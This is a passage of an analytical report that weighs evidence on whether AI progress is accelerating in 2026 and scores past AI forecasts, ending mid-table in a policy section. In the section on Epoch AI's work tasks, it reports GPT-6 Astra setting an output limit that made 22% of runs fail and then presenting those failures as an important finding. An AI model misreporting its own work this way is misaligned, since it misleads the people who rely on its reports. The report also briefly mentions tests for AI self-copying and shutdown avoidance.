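The other two explanations predict a widening gap. One is that models might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors that carry over from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months. A commenter objected that junior programmers who master week-long tasks don't automatically become good at month-long ones. The other is that AI might have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, not four times as they reported, and that this would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast because research also needs computing power. He considered a fluke or a jump in computing power most plausible.

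By autumn, the faster progress no longer looked like a fluke. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), though it had no decisive evidence about the cause. dprkay gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR also argued against the explanation that scores jumped once and then kept rising at the old rate. But a jump followed by a smaller increase in the rate would still fit the data, so the 1.9 figure may overstate how fast Anthropic will continue to improve.

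### OpenAI's loss record

The largest change in any 2026 series is in pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain calculated that loss on OpenAI's test code fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. The capability indexes show no matching break in trend.

The case for a one-off jump is strong. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, which dates from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results all at once. OpenAI could then apply computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. On this account, loss fell quickly because OpenAI cleared a backlog, and AI's help with research need not have contributed.

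At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, as much as it would in five years at the old rate. A backlog of two years' progress at the old rate would explain less than half of that drop. But the old rate was low because pretraining had stalled, so it is a poor guide to how much progress two normal years would have brought.

A longer baseline avoids this problem. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss of GPT-4 at about 0.91 and that of a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Loss therefore fell by 0.15 between March 2023 and November 2026 at the latest, or about 0.04 a year. If the backlog explains the break, loss should soon return to falling at about that rate. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take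 about five months at the rate since February, and a year and a half at 0.04 a year.

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as placing GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a very large model released 14 months earlier. The first part of the drop therefore returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached, and only the drop after GPT-5.5 went below that level.

The measurement may also be at fault. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. He also notes that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, far too early to cause a break in 2026. A more serious possibility is that OpenAI trained its newer models on more code like that in the test, which would lower the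 loss on the test more than it improved their general ability.

Better data can bring repeated gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from data averages about 1.5-fold a year, so at least in small models, it has been more than a single improvement.

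The loss record is roughly twice as likely under acceleration as under continuation. It would have been stronger evidence for acceleration if the capability indexes had also started rising faster.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on 11 November 2026. The score was about five points above the 14-point trend, so Fable 5.2 arrived about four months early. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later.

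Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the best score a year before as about 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the year's gain 20 points. With the curves from the invented example, a gain of 20 points would favour acceleration over continuation by 1.6 to 1, but a gain of 18 points would reverse the result, favouring continuation by 1.5 to 1.

The index isn't precise enough to measure a two-point difference reliably. Gemini 3 Pro's 95% interval runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and later reports gave 169. Measuring the yearly gain on the day of a new record also overstates it, because the best score then stays the same until the next record.

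How far to update also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Lee scored GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is larger than Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Someone asking whether AI will speed up its own development should give the software score more weight.

The rise in METR's time horizon is harder to explain as a small jump. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a one-off gain from reinforcement learning would push the long-term trend forward by less than a year. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours is two doublings above the trend projected from GPT-5. With a doubling time of seven months, that puts it 14 months ahead. Either the one-off gain was larger than expected or something else has added to it.

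But the speed-up depends partly on the success rate chosen to measure it. The 50% and 80% horizons used to lengthen together, and a commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* was surprised to see them diverge. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it at 80%. A speed-up only in the 50% horizon would be much less useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

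### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Steady progress can produce a rise from 2.5% to 41% in 13 months, because percentage scores follow an S-curve that is steepest in the middle. In formulas like Epoch AI's, the same gain in ability that raises one model's score from 2.5% to 5% would raise another's from 41% to 59%. For the same reason, the doubling from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 isn't by itself a sign of faster progress. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, which may have raised its score.

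The 41% score is very hard to reconcile with a plateau. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, but even half that figure would be eight times the best score of a year earlier.

AI models' results are less impressive on Epoch AI's tests, which use tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research. Its staff grade the models by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

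In November, Hong (2026) tested the new models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and again no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than its predecessor on Epoch AI's index but did no better on this work. A model can therefore gain on the index without getting any better at office work, at least at first.

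Two rounds of testing a few weeks apart can't show whether progress has changed speed. They also leave out successes, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Higher scores alongside continued failure are about equally likely whether progress is continuing at the same pace or accelerating.

OpenAI has a similar figure for its own work. Its agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). This is more evidence against a plateau, but seven months is too short to show whether the rate of progress has changed.

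### Discoveries

A faster rate of discovery would be the most direct sign that AI was speeding up research. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased that rate.

Such counts need careful handling because they rise when more people search, when AI makes searching easier, or when laboratories publicise results they would once have left to specialists. A count from August also misses the autumn's mathematical results. In November, for example, Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known problems in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

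Steady progress can also produce a burst of discoveries, as it did the sudden jump in Atlantic crossing speeds. A slight improvement may take a model from proving no hard theorems to proving several. OpenAI's account fits this pattern, since it links the first groundbreaking results to a particular level of loss. The number of famous problems is also limited, so they may be solved in a wave.

A burst of new theorems is only somewhat more likely if AI progress is accelerating. Advances in algorithms for training AI would be a better test because, unlike theorems, they feed back into AI progress. OpenAI has said that a comparable burst of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

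### Adding up 2026

The table gives rough estimates of how probable each result was under each story. Continuation here means progress of about 14 index points a year, with any faster stretch being a one-off jump. Acceleration means a lasting rate of about 24 points a year. Decline means the best available models get worse. These results provide almost no evidence for or against a decline in service, which can accompany any of the other stories.

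| Result in 2026 | Decline | Plateau | Continuation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss falls at least five times as fast as before | 3% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Best index score rises 18 to 22 points in a year | Under 1% | Under 1% | 14% | 21% |
| Remote Labor Index rises from 2.5% to about 41% | 1% | 1% | 20% | 35% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks: scores of 65% to 82%, none up to standard | 10% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
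| A burst of major results in mathematics | 3% | 5% | 30% | 45% |

The index row comes from the bell curves, except that the plateau gets up to 1% to allow for fatter tails. The other rows don't come from a formula, and they are affected by hindsight, since people tend to find a result less surprising once they know it, so readers who disagree with those numbers can substitute their own.

If the five results were independent, they would favour acceleration over continuation by about 7 to 1. But three of them depend heavily on one model, Fable 5.2, and the other two on OpenAI's recent pretraining. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.9 to 1. Someone who began the year with 65% on continuation and 20% on acceleration would then end it with acceleration at about 37% of the two accounts' combined probability, which is easier to defend than the 68% they would reach by ignoring the overlap.

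The same correction weakens the evidence against a plateau that had already begun, from about 13,000 to 1 in favour of continuation to 24 to 1. That is still enough to overcome most reasonable priors, but it is not evidence against a plateau that starts in 2029.

### Observations that would separate the stories

Forecasters can avoid hindsight bias by choosing the evidence and assigning its probabilities before the results arrive. Each range in the next table shows where a result would probably fall if a given story were true. A result between two ranges should change a forecaster's view very little.

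| Measure and date | Decline | Plateau | Continuation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over Fable 5.2 on the same version of Epoch AI's index, by 31 December 2027 | None, and new flagships score below old ones | Under 7 points | 9 to 19 points | Over 22 points |
| METR's longest 50% time horizon on 31 December 2027 | No new record | Under 80 hours | 200 to 900 hours | Over 1,400 hours |
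| Fall in log-perplexity of OpenAI's best released model on the same code, December 2026 to December 2027 | None | Under 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.07 | Over 0.12 |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index on 30 June 2027 | No new record | Under 50% | Over 70% | Over 70% |
| Kinds of Epoch AI work task, out of five, on which a model meets the employee standard by 31 December 2027 | None | None | One to three | Four or five |
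| Rent of an Nvidia H100 chip, December 2027 against December 2026 | Down over 40% | Down over 40% | Down 10% to 40% | Up |
| Share of a fixed set of private tasks that a $20 subscription completes, December 2027 against December 2026 | At least 10 points lower | Within 10 points | At least 10 points higher | At least 10 points higher |

The index row is the best one for distinguishing a one-time jump from a new rate of progress. If the index rises 14 points a year after a jump, or 24 points a year under a new rate, the two forecasts would be only about six points apart at the end of June 2027, which is close to the margin of error, but about 11 points apart by the end of December. Comparing models on the same version of the index prevents later revisions from creating or hiding a gain.

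The Remote Labor Index can reveal a plateau six months sooner, but it can't distinguish steady progress from acceleration. At its recent pace, the best score would reach about 83% by June, leaving little room for faster progress to show. The loss row has the opposite weakness, because a slow fall might mean either that research had slowed or that little unpredictability was left to remove. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the difficulties with limits based on perplexity. The time horizon row depends on METR finding tasks that take people months.

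Todd's indicator, the price of renting chips, is useful because it doesn't depend on any benchmark. If the value of AI workers grows faster than companies can build chips to run them, that price should rise. Computing power normally becomes about 30% cheaper each year, but by spring 2026 its price had risen 30% in four months. A shortage caused by export controls or a factory fire would also raise rents, so a forecaster should check chip supply before treating a rise as evidence of acceleration.

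## How well past forecasts of AI progress have done

Many forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates, including some from people who expected a plateau or a decline. They came from tournaments, expert panels, long scenarios and newspaper interviews, so their quality varies a lot. A fair comparison needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward forecasters for claiming more confidence than they have.

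### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, as they do under this one. The gap without the square is not proper, because a person who believes 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 after saying 70%, but only 0.30 after saying 100%.

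A second proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who gave the outcome zero probability gets an infinitely bad score.

### The 2022 tournament

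In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

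| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and with a correlation of 0.8 between them, the ratio falls to 3.4 to 1.

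Across all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

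Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. These results support starting from the assumption that current trends will continue, although the comparison favors the simple programs because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

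In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for professional forecasts of several AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts made at the end of 2024 were much closer to what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and recruited through X and a newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

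| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
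| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The largest errors were about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Even a group that leaned towards fast progress underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The group also expected public concern to rise far more than it did.

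People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast a year of benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected such machines later, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term view. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* has a longer record of one-year forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026) grades its own 69 forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts don't include probabilities, so they can't be scored with a proper scoring rule. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the forecasts were.

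### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger effort, in which 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer regular surveys about AI. In August and September 2025, the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

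It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Some panellists with higher forecasts had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who expected a solution within a year and a half to a problem later identified as Navier–Stokes. Another company solved that problem slightly later than he had predicted. Some panellists with lower forecasts argued that such problems require deep conceptual breakthroughs, which current AI could not make. Others gave low forecasts partly because the prize rules require at least two years between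 publication and award, so the 10% is an imperfect measure of how much they underestimated the technology.

Wording matters even more for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). In mid-2026, its median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires that an AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof, which came from a mathematician working with Claude, doesn't clearly meet either condition.

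The panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In April and May 2026, experts forecast that the longest horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling about every seven months, the older pace. Doubling every 3.5 months, the newer pace, would have given about eight hours. Extending a trend is a good rule, but forecasters still have to decide which trend to extend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

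The panel's long-range forecasts changed much less. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, expected this to happen in 2050. In the nine months to spring 2026, the panel's estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose slightly, more among superforecasters than experts. A single rise is normal, but if the estimates keep rising with each survey, panellists should anticipate further rises and raise their estimates at once.

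### Two sides that barely moved

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether discussion could narrow a large disagreement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, read, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

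A sceptical group and a worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release, not to the sceptics' arguments.

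Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Differences in what they expected to happen soon were not the main reason either. The groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between them.

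Both sides also thought AI would probably surpass people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, but they disagreed far more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak test of which side was right about the risk. Settling whether AI is accelerating would therefore leave much of this dispute unresolved.

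### Scenarios written years ahead

Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Kokotajlo foresaw expensive language models and popular chatbots. At least one of his predictions was too slow. He had AI matching expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached roughly that level in 2022.

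This is an impressive five-year forecast, but people remember it because it did well. Nobody has counted and scored all the scenarios that others wrote in 2021, including the forgotten ones.

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The scenario includes many numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could compare its pace with that of actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that progress overall was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

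OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well below the forecast. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. AI's help with research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much it helped at the start.

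The 65% comes from averaging by category, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable, and it gives a less flattering result than either of those figures.

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. It had dropped the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the increase doesn't show that reality was catching up. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the update conceded that this had apparently not happened. The biggest numerical error was in predicting public concern about AI, which the 2025 survey overestimated.

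A good record for 2025 mostly shows that the authors extended existing trends well, because the scenario's steep part, which is a harder test, comes later. In one central version of their timelines model, AI completes tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra completes tasks of about 40 hours with 50% success, so the tasks it completes with 80% success must be shorter. Unless a company has a far better model that it hasn't released, the forecast will miss by more than a factor of three.

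Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made similar predictions in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he expected AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) counts three major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong: that freely downloadable models would fade.

### The argument over AI 2027's model

The dates in *AI 2027* drew on a computer model of only about 300 lines. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) found serious problems with it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that defends acting on imperfect forecasts, lists several of them. One is that the model gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite within a few years, however short it is at the start.

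As in the OECD's accelerating scenario, the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on the length of the first doubling, not on the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, a model that could manage only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon in 40 months, and so would a model with a four-hour horizon. Measurements of how capable AI is now therefore can't improve such a forecast much.

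titotal also found that one curve, fitted to benchmark results, played no part in the simulation it was supposed to inform, and that a curve the team showed to the public didn't match the ones in the model.

The AI Futures Project admitted "a few outright errors" in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* but rejected most of the criticisms. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved one median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder, based on Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The team argued that intuition plus a model is still better than intuition alone.

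That is true only if people don't trust the model more than it deserves. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, later than the model's date of December 2028, because he allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Readers who saw a precise date and a computer simulation had less reason to make that allowance.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra forecast when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI capable of this, using biological comparisons that ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, methods would improve and budgets would grow. The median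 date was around 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to around 2040.

Cotra's main forecast can't be scored yet, but one of its inputs can be checked. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years, which would be a gain of about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. If software has instead improved threefold a year, the gain is about 730-fold. The difference equals three and a half years of growth in the largest training runs, which have been quadrupling in size each year.

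Having a model didn't stop Cotra from revising it, and in the 2025 survey Cotra came third out of 421.

### Predictions of a plateau

Some predictions of a plateau have clearly failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year a text-only model from OpenAI could correctly answer a question about this example. In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, though he said he might be wrong. GPT-5 later scored 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. More recently, the S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 failed within weeks of publication.

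Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has a more mixed record. His article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He gave no date for the wall, and he could fairly say that the unreliability he criticized persisted. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of that year there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, a price war and no massive advance, and that GPT-5 would either not be out or be disappointing.

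Much of that came true. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, and prices fell sharply. But the forecast missed that progress on Epoch AI's index would more than double in speed, just as OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September.

Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, Marcus comes out ahead on average even if AI has a 90% chance of success, so taking the bet doesn't show that he confidently expects a plateau.

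Confident predictions of very fast progress have failed too. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. By then, the best agent had completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so their hit rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. They are evidence against specific claims that AI had already reached its limit, but much weaker evidence against a plateau in 2030, which none of the forecasters predicted.

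### Predictions of a decline

Predictions that the best models will get worse by a given date are hard to find. Dated predictions about AI companies' finances are more common. In August 2023, *Analytics India Magazine* warned that OpenAI might go bankrupt by the end of 2024 unless it got more funding, and cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run. OpenAI did not go bankrupt. Microsoft had reportedly committed $10 billion to it in January 2023, enough to pay $700,000 a day for 39 years, though OpenAI also had many other costs.

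In July 2024 Ed Zitron argued that OpenAI could last more than two years only if, among other things, it raised more money than any startup in history. OpenAI has lasted, but it also raised record sums, so its survival neither confirms nor refutes his forecast.

The consultancy Gartner did better with a narrower claim, predicting in July 2024 that companies would abandon at least 30% of their generative AI projects after a trial by the end of 2025. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, companies said they had scrapped an average of 46% of their AI trials before putting them to use. The survey counted AI projects of all kinds, so the match is only rough. Abandoned trials are also compatible with rising revenue and better models, both of which followed.

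### Solar panels, births and oil

The International Energy Agency's solar power forecasts are the best known of the official forecasts that Alexander lists as levelling off too early. Year after year, the agency's main scenarios showed annual additions of solar capacity staying roughly flat, but the world installed about 40 gigawatts in 2014 and about 600 in 2024. The agency says its scenarios are not forecasts, because they show what would happen under existing or announced policies. Many readers used them as forecasts anyway, and the errors were all underestimates.

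South Korea's statistics office made a similar mistake in 2019, when it expected the fertility rate to bottom out at 0.86 children per woman in 2021 and then recover. The rate was 0.72 in 2023. It has since risen a little, so the fall did end, as the office expected, but later and at a lower rate than it had forecast.

Alexander chose levelling-off forecasts that failed, but at least one famous forecast of this kind succeeded. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and declined for decades. Hubbert had an advantage over people who predict a plateau for AI, because he could use geologists' estimates of how much oil was in the ground. Drilling in shale rock eventually pushed production above the old peak, so his forecast held only for the older method of extraction.

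### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, often presented as the opposite of *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Their view allows for AI to keep improving rather than plateau.

Members of both teams published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* that November. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, but that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived soon. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet. They expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, but thought they might still fail regularly at everyday tasks. Both sides supported outside audits and wanted governments to watch for a secret, self-accelerating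 research effort.

*AI 2027* and its critics Narayanan and Kapoor both expected models to top the benchmarks, so high scores in 2026 can't show which account is right. The months after AI takes over coding at a leading laboratory would be more informative. In *AI 2027*, research speeds up dramatically at that point, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks to slow it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially against teams, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI becomes superhuman at nearly everything. A large and lasting AI lead over trained people in an election-forecasting tournament would count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Their prediction has no date, so the absence of such a lead by any particular year would not settle much.

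### The pull of a detailed story

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. It should have been no higher than the first, because every invasion followed by a break is also a break. Adding a cause made the break easier to imagine, so the forecasters judged it more likely.

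A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has an 11% chance of coming true in full. A scenario in which progress plateaus has the same problem. If it requires human-written data to run out, substitutes to fail, no new method to arrive and investors to withdraw, and each step has a 60% chance given the ones before, the full scenario has a 13% chance.

The many details in a scenario like *AI 2027* are a good reason not to give the full story a high probability, but its main claim may be much more likely. For example, AI could take over coding even if China did not centralise its laboratories. Readers can judge the main claim by assessing only the details it depends on. The other details are still useful for checking whether events are following the scenario.

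### From one year to ten

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Philip Tetlock, who studied thousands of political forecasts over two decades, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Both results are reasons to give much less weight to a good one-year record when judging long-term forecasts, though neither proves that long-term skill doesn't exist.

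The size of the discount can be made explicit. Suppose one forecaster's one-year record favours them over a rival by 5 to 1. If the same skill decided ten-year questions, they would have an 83% chance of being the better guide. If there is only a 20% chance that the skills are connected, and the record is otherwise irrelevant, that falls to

0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 50% ≈ 57%

The 20% is a guess, and it should be higher when the long-term claim depends on the same mechanism as the short-term one. A forecaster who has predicted the growth of computing power well for five years deserves some trust about the next five, but that record is little evidence about whether AI will start to improve itself or how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

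The next batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1.

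## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

A good record on one-year forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy over the next ten years, so a ministry can't settle the dispute about AI by finding the best forecaster. It has to choose a policy anyway. Analysts call this situation deep uncertainty, which means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The ministry can still compare policies by how badly each would do if the assumptions behind it were wrong.

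### Three policies and three futures

Suppose the ministry can wait, restrict the largest training runs now, or build capacity. Building capacity means hiring people to test new models and giving a regulator the staff and legal powers to respond to the results. The payoffs below are invented, and zero means the country is no better or worse off than today.

| Policy | Decline | Plateau | Acceleration |
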